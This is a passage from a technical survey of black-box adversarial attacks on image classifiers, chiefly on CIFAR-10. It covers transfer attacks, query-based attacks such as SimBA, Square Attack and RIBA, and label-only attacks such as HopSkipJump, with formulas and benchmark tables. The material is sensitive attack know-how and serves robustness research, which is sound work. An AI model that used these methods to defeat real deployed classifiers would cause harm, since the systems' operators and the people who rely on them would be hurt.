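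Several methods try to stop the attack from fitting the surrogate so closely. The simplest is momentum, which combines each new gradient with the earlier ones. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, give the standard formula. With the loss written so that the attacker raises it, it becomes

$$m_{k+1} = \mu\, m_k + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(m_{k+1})\big)$$

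Dividing by the sum of the absolute slopes keeps one steep gradient from outweighing the others. The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous running total carries over to each step. Suppose $\mu = 1$ and the scaled slopes for one colour value are 3, −2 and 2 in three successive steps. The plain attack moves the value up, down and up. With momentum, the running totals are 3, 1 and 3, so the value goes up each time.

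Another family of methods alters the image at random before each gradient computation, so that the perturbation has to work on many versions of the image. The best known, input diversity (DI), shrinks the image with probability $p$ and pads it back to its original size. If the image is scaled to 0.9 of its original width, a CIFAR-10 image becomes about 29 pixels wide, and the padding can shift it by up to three pixels. The attacker resizes the image only while computing the perturbation and submits the perturbed image at its normal size.

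Later methods use more elaborate changes. Admix blends in small portions of other images, and SSA alters the image's frequencies. SIA, from 2023, rearranges the image in blocks and applies a random transformation to each block. BSR also shuffles blocks and rotates them slightly. Liang and colleagues add changes of perspective, as if the camera had moved. In attacks on ConViT, a transformer, using a ResNet-50 surrogate, momentum alone succeeded on 13.7% of images, and perspective changes raised this to 49.3%. More flexible distortions did worse, with 23.0% for elastic warping, so more variety isn't always better. These are not CIFAR-10 networks, and CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 images have less detail to distort.

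The most useful comparison for CIFAR-10 is in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the Bayesian paper's group. It tests many methods under one protocol, with a ResNet-18 surrogate, 50 steps, a budget of 4/255 and all 10,000 test images. It also tests them on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 8/255. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the methods.

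| Method | CIFAR-10, average of six models | CIFAR-10, PyramidNet only | ImageNet, average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterated attack | 43.5 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
| Smoothed gradient (TI) | 43.6 | 12.9 | 23.1 |
| Momentum | 47.4 | 14.2 | 27.1 |
| Copies at several brightness scales (SI) | 50.4 | 17.0 | 27.9 |
| Admix | 53.7 | 18.3 | 38.2 |
| Input diversity (DI) | 56.9 | 21.4 | 44.5 |
| LinBP | 64.1 | 27.4 | 35.9 |
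| Bayesian surrogate, no retraining | 68.0 | 27.8 | 56.4 |
| LGV, with retraining | 79.4 | 41.0 | 45.2 |
| Bayesian surrogate, retrained | 83.4 | 48.5 | 56.1 |
| The same with random inputs | 85.5 | 55.8 | 75.2 |

On CIFAR-10, momentum adds about four points to the plain attack and input diversity adds 13. LinBP skips some of the network's non-linear steps when computing the gradient, without changing the image. It works better than input diversity on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNet, so an ImageNet ranking is a poor guide to choosing a method for CIFAR-10.

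The gain from input diversity also depends on how often the attack succeeds without it. Jiang and Chen added it to a momentum attack at 8/255 that already succeeded on 83.9% of CIFAR-10 images. It raised the success rate by 3.9 points when applied with probability 0.4, but by only 0.5 when applied at every step. For the two adversarially trained surrogates, applying it at every step lowered the success rate by 8.4 and 7.1 points. On ImageNet, it added 14.9 points for a normal surrogate, nearly four times the best gain on CIFAR-10.

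Results for the newer transformations vary a lot between papers too. When Jiang and Chen ran ten methods in one library, transferring images from a normal ResNet-50 to Swin-B on ImageNet, SIA succeeded on 25.2% of images and plain momentum on 23.9%. That is a small gain for a method that later researchers treat as one of the strongest baselines. A result on one attacked model isn't enough to dismiss SIA, but the large gains in papers that introduce new methods aren't necessarily typical.

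### Several surrogates, or a whole distribution of them

An attacker can also use several surrogates at once. An ensemble attack looks for one perturbation that raises the average loss over $M$ models:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} L(\theta_j, x + \delta, y)$$

An attack on several surrogate models at once favours perturbations that work on all of them, because one that exploits a quirk of a single model has little effect on the others. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* concludes that combining surrogates raises transfer, and that fine-tuning them first raises it further. However, the attacker has to train or find every model and compute a gradient for each at every step.

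Li, Guo and colleagues get a similar effect from a single network by treating its weights as uncertain. In the simplest version, the attacker adds small random numbers, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to all the weights of a trained ResNet-18. Each draw gives a slightly different network. The attack averages the loss over several draws and makes new ones at the next step, so it uses many surrogates without training each one separately.

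Most random draws are slightly worse classifiers than the original, so the authors also retrain the network to tolerate changes to its weights:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\Delta\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta + \Delta\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

This has the same form as adversarial training, except that the inner maximum is over changes to the weights rather than the pixels. The change $\Delta\theta$ has a size limit, and a single gradient approximates the worst case within that limit. With $\sigma = 0.009$, this retraining raised the lowest test accuracy among 100 random draws from 90.59% to 91.91%. A last refinement, SWAG, replaces the uniform noise with a distribution estimated from how the weights moved during training.

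The paper's CIFAR-10 table shows what each addition contributes to an iterated attack at 4/255. The figures are percentage success rates, averaged over ten runs.

| Surrogate | VGG-19 | WRN-28-10 | ResNeXt-29 | DenseNet | PyramidNet | GDAS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary ResNet-18 | 37.5 | 57.0 | 58.0 | 52.8 | 12.7 | 40.3 | 43.1 |
| Random weights | 52.3 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 69.6 | 19.6 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
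| Random weights, retrained | 78.8 | 91.6 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 41.5 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| The same with SWAG | 85.1 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 48.9 | 83.9 | 83.4 |

Retraining contributes more than the other two changes together. It also requires more from the attacker, who needs images for the same task, which on CIFAR-10 means the attacked models' training data. Success varies widely between models. The best version fools ResNeXt-29 on 95% of images and PyramidNet on fewer than half.

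The follow-up randomly changes the image as well as the weights, which raises the average success rate from 83.4% to 85.5%. Most of the gain comes from PyramidNet, where success rises by seven percentage points. The rates for WRN-28-10, ResNeXt-29 and DenseNet hardly change, perhaps because they were already high.

The 57.4% for random weights comes from the value of $\sigma$ that did best against the attacked models, and an attacker with one attempt per image couldn't choose $\sigma$ that way. Both papers also use only a ResNet-18 as the CIFAR-10 surrogate, so they don't show whether images made on a Bayesian VGG or DenseNet would transfer equally well. Even so, the rise from 43% to 83% is too large for the choice of $\sigma$ to explain, and the main methods rank in the same order on all six networks.

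On ImageNet, Li, Guo and colleagues compared their method with ensembles. Adversarial images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 had an average success rate of about 27% on seven unseen networks. An ensemble of four different architectures averaged 46.6%, and SVRE, a more careful way of combining the same four, averaged 57.5%. The retrained Bayesian ResNet-50 averaged 92.2%, and adding a second architecture and SVRE raised this only to 93.7%. Many variants of one retrained network did better than a few separate networks, although the networks in the ordinary ensembles had not been retrained.

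### Attacking CIFAR-10 without CIFAR-10 images

All these surrogates were trained on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who has only ImageNet and public ImageNet classifiers. This attacker has no CIFAR-10 data or models trained on it, and can't send queries.

The attacker trains a generator, a network that takes in an image and outputs an altered version in a single pass. The usual loss is of limited use here, because it depends on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the attacked model has ten different ones. The generator instead learns to disrupt an intermediate layer of the ImageNet classifier, where the network represents more general features of the image. Let $h(x)$ be that layer's output and $G(x)$ the altered image. Training on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs minimises the cosine similarity

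$$\cos\big(h(G(x)),\, h(x)\big) = \frac{h(G(x)) \cdot h(x)}{\|h(G(x))\|_2 \, \|h(x)\|_2}$$

so that the altered image looks as different as possible to that layer. A clipping step then keeps each colour value within the budget. After training, the attacker can feed in a CIFAR-10 image, or any other, without computing a gradient for it.

The attacked CIFAR-10 model classified 93.78% of unaltered test images correctly. With perturbations limited to 10/255, a generator trained against VGG-16 lowered its accuracy to 57.38%. PGD on the same surrogate lowered it to 79.63%, and CDA, the best earlier generator, lowered it to 66.41%. The choice of surrogate also mattered, as a generator trained against DenseNet-169 lowered accuracy only to 72.02%.

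Two additions improved the VGG-16 generator. Randomly varying the mean and spread of the pixel values during training, to imitate datasets other than ImageNet, lowered the accuracy to 52.81%. Giving more weight to the parts of the image where the classifier's layer responds most strongly lowered it to 55.16%. Training against an ensemble of four ImageNet models lowered it to 54.96% without either addition, 52.97% with the weighting and 50.99% with the random variation. If the images the model originally misclassified stayed misclassified, these accuracies correspond to success rates of 41% to 46%.

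The results are stable across training runs. Training the basic VGG-16 generator five times gave a mean accuracy of 57.16%, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. Using both additions with VGG-16 alone gave 50.74%, about as low as the best ensemble, so an ensemble isn't essential for this result, although it helped much more on several of the paper's other datasets.

The size of the source dataset probably matters more. When Zhang and colleagues trained the generator on 5,794 bird photographs against a bird classifier, the CIFAR-10 model kept 82.62% accuracy, whereas even the least effective of the four ImageNet surrogates reduced it to 72.02%. The surrogate changed along with the data, so the number of images may not explain the whole difference.

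An attacker with CIFAR-10's own training images can do much better. Adversarial images made on Jiang and Chen's ordinary ResNet-18 surrogate cut the average accuracy of the two attacked models to about 16%, with a smaller perturbation budget of 8/255. The gap between 16% and 51% isn't an exact measure of how much the training images help, because the attacked models and attack methods also differ. But it is large enough that a transfer rate from a CIFAR-10 surrogate shouldn't be used to predict how well an outsider would do against a model trained on private images.

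## Experiments in which the model returns class probabilities

An attacker who can read a model's class probabilities doesn't need a surrogate model, because changes in those probabilities show which small changes to an image help the attack. The results below are for undefended models and, unless marked otherwise, non-targeted attacks.

### A loss that needs only probabilities

The attacker first needs a number that falls as the model gets closer to a mistake. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack compares logits, which a black-box model doesn't return. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, replaced the logits with the logarithms of the probabilities. For an image with true class $y$, the resulting margin is

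$$m(x) = \log p_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} \log p_j(x)$$

The margin is positive while the model gives the right label and negative once another class has a higher probability. Softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same total, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. The attacker can therefore compute the same margin as someone who can see the logits, and needs only the two highest probabilities to do so.

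The logarithm matters because trained classifiers are usually very confident. Suppose a change to a cat image moves "cat" from 0.9990 to 0.9985 and "dog" from 0.0008 to 0.0013. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks by only 0.001, but the difference between their logarithms falls from 7.13 to 6.64, about 7% of the way to a wrong label. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) found that their attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 needed 107 queries on average with logarithms and 579 without them.

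ZOO looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising

$$\|x^* - x\|_2^2 + c \, \max\big(m(x^*),\, 0\big)$$

The second term becomes zero once the label is wrong, and from then on the attack only minimizes the image's distance from the original. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attack tests up to nine values of $c$ for each image.

### What a full gradient costs

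To minimise this, the attacker needs slopes, and can estimate each one from two queries. If $f$ is the quantity to minimise and $e_i$ is an image with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the slope for colour value $i$ is roughly

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

The method of finite differences estimates the gradient using two queries for each colour value in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so one full gradient takes 6,144 queries, and a ten-step iterated attack takes 61,440. Under the usual limits of 2,000 to 20,000 queries, that attack could complete at most three steps.

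At each step, ZOO picks 128 colour values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, and changes those values without first estimating the full gradient. After 24 steps, each colour value in the image has been changed once on average.

Chen and colleagues tested ZOO on 200 CIFAR-10 images, using the same network as Carlini and Wagner. They set no distance limit and allowed 1,000 steps for each value of $c$. The attack succeeded on every image, with an average l2 distance of 0.200, compared with 0.180 for the white-box attack it is based on, so estimated slopes were nearly as good as real ones. The paper reports running time (3.4 minutes per image, against 0.2 for the white-box attack) but not the number of queries. A thousand steps take 256,000 queries, and a later estimate put the total at about 510,000 per image.

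ZOO also did much better than attacks made using a substitute model trained on the attacked model's outputs. FGSM on the substitute succeeded on 76.1% of images, and Carlini and Wagner's attack on it succeeded on 25.3%. The comparison is weak because the substitute's training started from only 150 images. FGSM was also allowed to change each colour value by 0.4, or 102 steps out of 255.

Chen and colleagues set $h$ to 0.0001, which is at most about a fortieth of the gap between adjacent colour values. With this setting, the attack works only if the model accepts unrounded pixel values.

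### Measuring fewer directions

In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues reduce the number of queries from 6,144 to 768 by measuring colour values in groups. They divide the 3,072 values at random into 384 groups of eight, shift all eight values in a group together, and use the average slope for the whole group.

Suppose the margin's slopes for the eight values in a group are 5, −1, 2, 1, −3, 4, 0.5 and −0.5. Their average is 1, so the attacker lowers all eight values, and the margin falls by 8 for each unit of change. If the attacker knew all eight slopes, it could move each value in the direction that lowers the margin, which would then fall by 17 per unit. Measuring the group together achieves almost half the effect with an eighth of the queries.

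The directions can also come from principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which a set of images varies most. Measuring the slope along the top 400 patterns takes 800 queries. Finding these patterns requires images similar to the training data, but using random groups requires no data.

Bhagoji and colleagues compared several attacks on a ResNet-32 with 92.4% accuracy. The budget was 8/255, and they used 1,000 random test images.

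| Attack | Queries per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One step, every slope measured | 6,144 | 86.0% |
| One step, groups of eight | 768 | 66.8% |
| Ten steps, every slope measured | 61,440 | 100% |
| Ten steps, groups of eight | 7,680 | 99.0% |
| Random directions (SPSA) | 7,680 | 88.0% |
| Particle swarm | 7,700 | 89.2% |

Using ten rough gradients succeeded 99.0% of the time, against 86.0% for one accurate gradient with a similar number of queries. Both rates are slightly too high because the sample included images that the model already misclassified, probably about 76. The query counts cover each full attack, so they don't show how early an attack could have stopped on easy images. Even so, 7,680 queries is far below the 510,000 that Bhagoji and colleagues estimate for ZOO, or the 75,000 they estimate for Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's pixel search.

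These attacks depend on precise probabilities. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the model's outputs to two decimal places, no version of their attack succeeded on more than 28.0% of images. In the cat example above, 0.9990 and 0.9985 both become 1.00, so the attacker sees no change. But Bhagoji and colleagues kept the attack's settings the same, and an attacker who tried larger changes might do better.

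Natural evolution strategies (NES), the method that Ilyas and colleagues used in their query-limited attacks, replaces groups with random directions. The attacker draws $n$ random images $u_1, \dots, u_n$, each made of 3,072 normally distributed numbers, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2nh} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ m(x + h u_i) - m(x - h u_i) \big] \, u_i$$

If the margin rises sharply along $u_i$, that direction gets a large positive weight in the estimate, and the attacker moves the other way. Each estimate takes $2n$ queries, regardless of image size. The estimate is noisy when it uses few directions, but the errors tend to cancel over many steps.

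SPSA, in the table above, is closely related to NES and measures one random direction per step. Bhagoji and colleagues regard the two as equivalent and conclude that their own method has higher success rates and makes smaller changes. On CIFAR-10 their method did have a higher success rate, but it made larger changes, with an average l2 distance of 80.5 on the 0-to-255 scale for ten steps with groups of eight, against 44.4 for SPSA. They found that SPSA was very sensitive to its step sizes, so its 88.0% success rate is weak evidence about how well a carefully tuned NES attack would do.

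### Keeping a change only if it helps

All the attacks so far use queries to measure slopes, then change the image in a separate step. SimBA, the method in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, uses each query to test a change that it might keep. It picks a direction $q$ from a fixed set, subtracts $\alpha q$ from the image, and queries the model for its class probabilities. If the true class has become less likely, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it tries adding $\alpha q$ instead, and if that doesn't help either, it tries another direction.

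Each direction takes one or two queries. If the probability changed linearly, one of the two signs would always help, and the attack would average 1.5 queries per accepted step. The directions are at right angles, so after $K$ accepted steps of size $\alpha$ the l2 distance is $\alpha \sqrt{K}$. For example, 25 steps of 0.1 give a distance of 0.5. With a larger $\alpha$, the attack usually reaches a wrong label sooner but changes the image more visibly.

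In the simplest version of SimBA, each direction changes a single colour value. Another version, SimBA-DCT, uses cosine waves that vary slowly across the image. These waves greatly reduce the number of queries on ImageNet but make little difference on CIFAR-10 because its images are so small. In a test that the paper labels as targeted, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with a cap of 10,000 queries, SimBA averaged 322 queries and SimBA-DCT averaged 353, both with 100% success.

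Other researchers have since measured SimBA on CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models and found quite different query counts. Krone and colleagues report a mean of 233 queries and a median of 116, with 99.81% success at 8/255 and a cap of 10,000 queries. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports a mean of 471 queries, or 440 for SimBA-DCT, with 99.8% success and a cap of 2,000. Much of the gap probably comes from the size of the changes made to the images. Zhou and colleagues tuned the steps to give an average l2 distance of about 0.58, while a budget of 8/255 permits l2 distances up to 1.74.

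### Square Attack

Square Attack also keeps only the changes that help, but each change covers a whole patch of the image. The l-infinity version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe, choose $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random for red, green and blue. Query the model and record the margin.
2. Pick a random position for a square with sides of $s$ pixels.
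3. For each of the three colours, choose $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ at random and add it to every pixel in the square. Clip the result to the budget and to valid colour values.
4. Query the model. If the margin has fallen, keep the change, and otherwise undo it.
5. Stop if the label is wrong or the queries have run out. If not, reduce $s$ when the schedule requires it and return to step 2.

The $2\epsilon$ in step 3 is large enough to move a value from one end of its allowed range to the other. For example, at a budget of 8/255, the stripes might change the pixel with red 200, green 120 and blue 3 to 208, 112 and 11. If a square then subtracts 16 from red and green and adds 16 to blue, red drops to 192. Green would drop to 96 and blue would rise to 27, but clipping returns them to 112 and 11, so neither changes.

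The attack changes every colour value by the full budget, either up or down, except where the result is clipped at 0 or 255. It therefore chooses between two options per value instead of 17, which reduces the number of candidate images from about $10^{3780}$ to about $10^{925}$. According to *Square Attack*, successful l-infinity perturbations usually have this form.

On CIFAR-10 the first squares cover about 30% of the image, which makes them 18 pixels wide. In a run of 10,000 queries, the covered share halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 iterations, and four more times after that. The sides shrink from 18 pixels to 12, 9, 6 and 4, and end at a single pixel. An invented run on a cat image whose margin starts at 6.0 might include these queries:

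| Query | Change tried | New margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vertical stripes | 4.1 | Starting point |
| 2 | 18 × 18 square | 4.6 | Undo |
| 3 | 18 × 18 square, elsewhere | 2.7 | Keep |
| 4 | 18 × 18 square, elsewhere | 2.9 | Undo |
| 12 | 12 × 12 square | 1.2 | Keep |
| 31 | 12 × 12 square | −0.1 | Keep and stop: the label is now "dog" |

Unlike SimBA, the attack can revisit a region and reverse an earlier choice, as happened to the red value above.

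Square perturbations suit attacks on convolutional networks because the first layer computes each output from a small window of the image, often 3 × 3 pixels. An attacker has the most influence on an output after changing every pixel in its window. A 6 × 6 square of changed pixels fills 16 such windows, compared with 14 for a 4 × 9 rectangle and 10 for a 3 × 12 rectangle, which have the same area. Thirty-six scattered pixels may not fill any.

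The paper tests these choices on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05, about 13/255. Changing scattered pixels, each with its own random signs, took 401 queries on average. Grouping the same number of pixels into a square reduced this to 153, and giving each colour a single sign throughout the square reduced it to 73. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average to 91. All versions succeeded on every image, so the averages are directly comparable. On another ImageNet model, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successes.

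The theory behind the attack is less complete than the experiments. The authors prove that this kind of random search reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat, but their proof covers the slower version with independent signs and ignores the limit on perturbation size. They show that one of its assumptions fails for the final version. The model may also still classify the image correctly at a point where the loss is nearly flat.

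The l2 version needs a different update because a larger perturbation in one part of the image leaves less of the budget for the rest. It picks two windows, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed budget to strengthen the perturbation in the other. If the two perturbations have l2 norms of 0.3 and 0.2, the remaining one can grow to $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2}$, or about 0.36, without increasing the total norm.

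The best CIFAR-10 test of the l-infinity version is by Krone and colleagues, who ran the attack on all 9,498 test images that their ResNet-18 labelled correctly. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a cap of 10,000 queries, it succeeded on every image, using a mean of 147 queries and a median of 67. The mean is about 2% of the queries needed to estimate one full gradient by finite differences, and it falls within the range of 126 to 412 queries measured on four other CIFAR-10 networks.

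### Using a surrogate to choose the queries

SimBA uses the same directions for every image. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) tests how much a better fixed set could help. It extracts the main directions shared by adversarial examples for many images. These worked much better than single pixels and better than the main directions of variation in the images themselves, but no better overall than cosine waves with a well-chosen number of frequencies. The paper concludes that cosine waves may already be about as good as any single fixed set of directions.

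A surrogate model can supply search directions for the particular image. Subspace Attack measures slopes only along directions that surrogate gradients span. With three surrogate gradients, each estimate would take six queries, two per direction, but would miss any part of the slope outside that span. P-RGF, by Cheng, Dong and colleagues, samples random directions biased towards the surrogate's gradient. Huang and Zhang's TREMBA uses a surrogate to train a generator that turns a short list of numbers into a perturbation. It then uses queries to search over those numbers, which are far fewer than the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

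CG-Attack uses surrogate models to learn which perturbations are likely to work on a given image, then queries the attacked model to adjust part of what it learned. Its CIFAR-10 experiments attack each of four models in turn, using the other three as surrogates. This design doesn't by itself test an attacker who lacks the attacked model's training data.

*Square Attack* points out that query counts leave out the work of training a surrogate. EigenBA, by Zhou and colleagues, avoids this work by using a pretrained network without further training. That network can have different classes from the attacked model because the attack uses only an intermediate layer, not the final labels.

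Let $h(x)$ be the output of that layer, a list of numbers representing the image's features. Its Jacobian $J$ records how each feature responds to each colour value. The attacker wants the change of a given size that alters the features most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le 1} \|J\delta\|_2$$

The solution is the right singular vector of $J$ with the largest singular value. The next singular vectors give the next most effective changes, each at right angles to the earlier ones. Like SimBA, EigenBA tries subtracting and then adding each vector in order, and keeps any change that lowers the true class's probability. After a set number of vectors, it computes a new Jacobian at the altered image.

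Take a toy image with three colour values and a surrogate with two features:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A step of length 0.1 changes the features by 0.5 along (0.6, 0.8, 0), by 0.1 along (0, 0, 1), and not at all along (0.8, −0.6, 0). EigenBA never queries along this last direction, because the query would be wasted if the attacked model relies on the same features.

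Zhou and colleagues prove that these directions are the most efficient choice under two assumptions: the attacker knows nothing about which features matter to the attacked model, and the attacked model's output depends only on the surrogate's features. The second assumption is unlikely to hold exactly for two separately trained networks, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

The CIFAR-10 experiment attacked a ResNet-18 using another ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It used 1,000 images with a limit of 2,000 queries, and counted each failed attack as 2,000 queries. There was no fixed distance limit, so the last column is needed to compare the methods.

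| Attack | Surrogate | Success rate | Mean queries | Mean l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | None | 99.8% | 471 | 0.578 |
| SimBA-DCT | None | 99.8% | 440 | 0.575 |
| One random feature at a time | CIFAR-100 | 99.7% | 135 | 0.524 |
| EigenBA | CIFAR-100 | 99.8% | 99 | 0.472 |

EigenBA used less than a quarter as many queries as SimBA-DCT and changed the images less. Most of the saving in queries comes from having a surrogate. A simpler attack, which follows the gradient of a randomly chosen feature of the surrogate, reduces the mean number of queries from 440 to 135. Using the singular vectors reduces it by another 36, to 99.

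Zhou and colleagues also used the attacked model itself as the surrogate, which is no longer a black-box attack, and the mean fell only to 88. The CIFAR-100 network was therefore almost as useful to EigenBA as the attacked model's own features.

They then damaged this surrogate by setting a random share of its parameters to zero. The attack needed an average of 130 queries with 20% of the parameters zeroed and 195 with 30%. With 40% zeroed it needed 382, still fewer than SimBA-DCT, but the average distance rose to 0.760, so the advantage was no longer clear. With 50% zeroed it needed 700 queries and the success rate fell to 92.1%, which suggests that using a poor surrogate can be worse than using none.

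The benefit also varies between datasets. On ImageNet, EigenBA averaged 518 queries when attacking a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18 surrogate, about half of SimBA-DCT's 1,056. On CIFAR-10, the reduction in queries was 78%.

### Global optimisers and reinforcement learning in 2026

In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) looked for better ways to search without a surrogate by testing seven general-purpose optimisers: a classical evolutionary algorithm, four versions of differential evolution, Grey Wolf Optimizer and INFO. Each keeps a population of candidate perturbations and combines the better ones to make new candidates. Each run used a population of 500 for up to 500 generations, or up to 250,000 queries.

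The attacked model was a small CIFAR-10 network similar to VGG. The optimisers searched for perturbations that made the true class less likely, with a penalty of weight $\alpha$ on perturbation size. At a budget of 0.01, about 2.6/255, almost every attack failed. The classical evolutionary algorithm had the best success rates, 81.8% at a budget of 0.1 and 97.4% at 0.2. Those budgets are about 25/255 and 51/255, or three and six times the usual limit.

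These results are weak for such large budgets, given that Square Attack succeeded on every image at 8/255, though on a different network. The study doesn't include Square Attack or any other specialised method. Its success rates are all multiples of 1/77, which suggests that it used only 77 images. With that sample size, the 81.8% success rate has a standard error of about four percentage points.

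Zarzecki and Arabas describe one column as the number of queries before the first success, but many entries are exactly 1.0 with no variation, so the column probably counts generations of 500 queries. If so, the evolutionary algorithm's best result at 0.2 took 4.2 generations, or roughly 2,100 queries, and its best result at 0.1 took about 6,000 queries.

Without the size penalty, every success recorded on CIFAR-10 has a count of 1, meaning that the random starting perturbations produced all the successes and the rest of the search added no more. Adding a small penalty raised the evolutionary algorithm's success rate at 0.2 from 57.1% to 97.4%. The authors suggest that the penalty draws the population towards smaller perturbations that still cause an error, but they don't test this explanation. They also left every optimiser at its default settings, so tuning could change the ranking.

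Zarzecki and Arabas mainly aim to promote these attacks as a test for optimisers. As evidence that the problem has many local optima, they show that repeated runs of a simple local search end with different perturbations. The search adds changes to random colour values until the label is wrong, then shrinks them one at a time. The different results alone don't establish that there are many local optima, because this search could end in different places even on a linear classifier, where many different sets of small changes can cross the same boundary.

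RIBA, a method by Krone and colleagues, gives a much stronger result. It borrows from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Here an action is a perturbation, and the reward is the margin with its sign reversed. RIBA starts afresh on every image. One part, the actor, stores a mean and a spread for each of the 3,072 colour values and draws perturbations from them. The other part, the critic, is a tiny network with six hidden units that learns to predict the reward for any perturbation.

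After each query, RIBA adds the perturbation and its reward to a record of past attempts. It updates the critic 40 times using this record, then updates the actor 120 times using the critic's predictions. None of these updates requires a query. A term in the actor's objective rewards variety, so that the actor doesn't settle on one perturbation too early. Like NES, RIBA searches with random perturbations, but it reuses the results of all its past queries, while the basic NES estimate uses each result once.

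On the same 9,498 images as the Square Attack test above, with the same budget and cap, RIBA needed a mean of 107 queries and a median of 50, compared with 147 and 67 for Square Attack. That is about a quarter fewer by either measure. Both attacks succeeded on every image, so excluded failures can't explain the difference.

Tuning may explain some of RIBA's lead over Square Attack. Krone and colleagues chose RIBA's settings on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the same kind of model they tested, but ran Square Attack with its suggested settings. These choices can matter a lot. In a test on 200 images, using the standard value for the variety term raised RIBA's mean from 107 queries to 306. When they moved to ImageNet and kept nearly all the settings fixed, RIBA lost its lead in mean queries. It averaged 239 against Square Attack's 221 on Inception-v3, and 311 against 204 on a vision transformer, although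 its median on the transformer was lower, at 79 against 102. RIBA has the best CIFAR-10 result here for an attack without a surrogate, but one network isn't enough to show that it is generally more efficient.

RIBA can also submit several perturbations at once, which helps an attacker limited more by waiting time than by the price of each query. Sending eight at a time reduced the average number of rounds from 107 to 24 but raised the total to about 192 queries. Sending 64 at a time took 13 rounds and about 830 queries.

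## Experiments in which the model returns only a label

A label-only attacker has no probabilities to compare, and most small changes to an image leave its label as it was. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, write what the attacker can see as a function with two values:

$$\phi(x') = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the model mislabels } x' \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

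The returned label stays the same under very small changes to almost any image, so the attacker has no slope to follow. The label changes only at the decision boundary, the surface that separates, for example, images labelled "cat" from all the others, and a label-only attacker has to work close to that surface. Most of these attacks therefore start from a mislabelled image and move it towards the original. Unless marked otherwise, the attacks below are non-targeted and the models are undefended.

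### Finding the boundary by halving

Suppose $x$ is a cat photograph and $z$ is random noise that the model labels "frog". The attacker can blend the two:

$$x(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda z$$

If the model returns "frog" at $\lambda = 0.5$, "cat" at 0.25 and "frog" at 0.375, there is a boundary between 0.25 and 0.375. Each query in this binary search halves the remaining interval, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of the line.

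Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, estimate that reaching a precision of 0.001 usually takes about 20 queries. The count is this high because some attacks search over l2 distances, which can be much larger than 1. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by their full range gives an l2 distance of 55.4, and narrowing that range to 0.001 takes 16 queries. A standard ImageNet input, which has 150,528 values, takes 19. That is a small number for one direction, but an attacker who has to measure hundreds of directions needs thousands of queries.

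The search finds a place where the label changes, but not always the one nearest the original. If the labels along the line run "cat", "dog", "cat", "frog", it may find the last change instead of the first.

### Boundary Attack

Brendel et al. introduced the first prominent attack of this kind, Boundary Attack, in 2017. It works as follows:

1. Start from an image that the model mislabels.
2. Draw a random perturbation that also brings the image slightly closer to the original.
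3. Query the result. If the model still mislabels it, keep the change, and otherwise undo it.
4. Return to step 2 until the queries run out.

The image moves randomly along the decision boundary and gradually gets closer to the original. The attack needs no surrogate model, but it requires many queries, partly because it makes no use of the changes it undoes.

### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, uses the failed changes too. Each round has three parts:

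1. Blend the current mislabelled image with the original, using binary search, until it lies almost on the boundary.
2. Add $B$ small random perturbations to that image, one at a time, and query each result. Use the answers to estimate which direction leads away from "cat".
3. Step in that direction. If the model answers "cat" again, shorten the step by a fixed factor and retry.

The step in part 3 gives the next binary search room to bring the image back to a point on the boundary that is closer to the original. The direction estimate is

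$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_k + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

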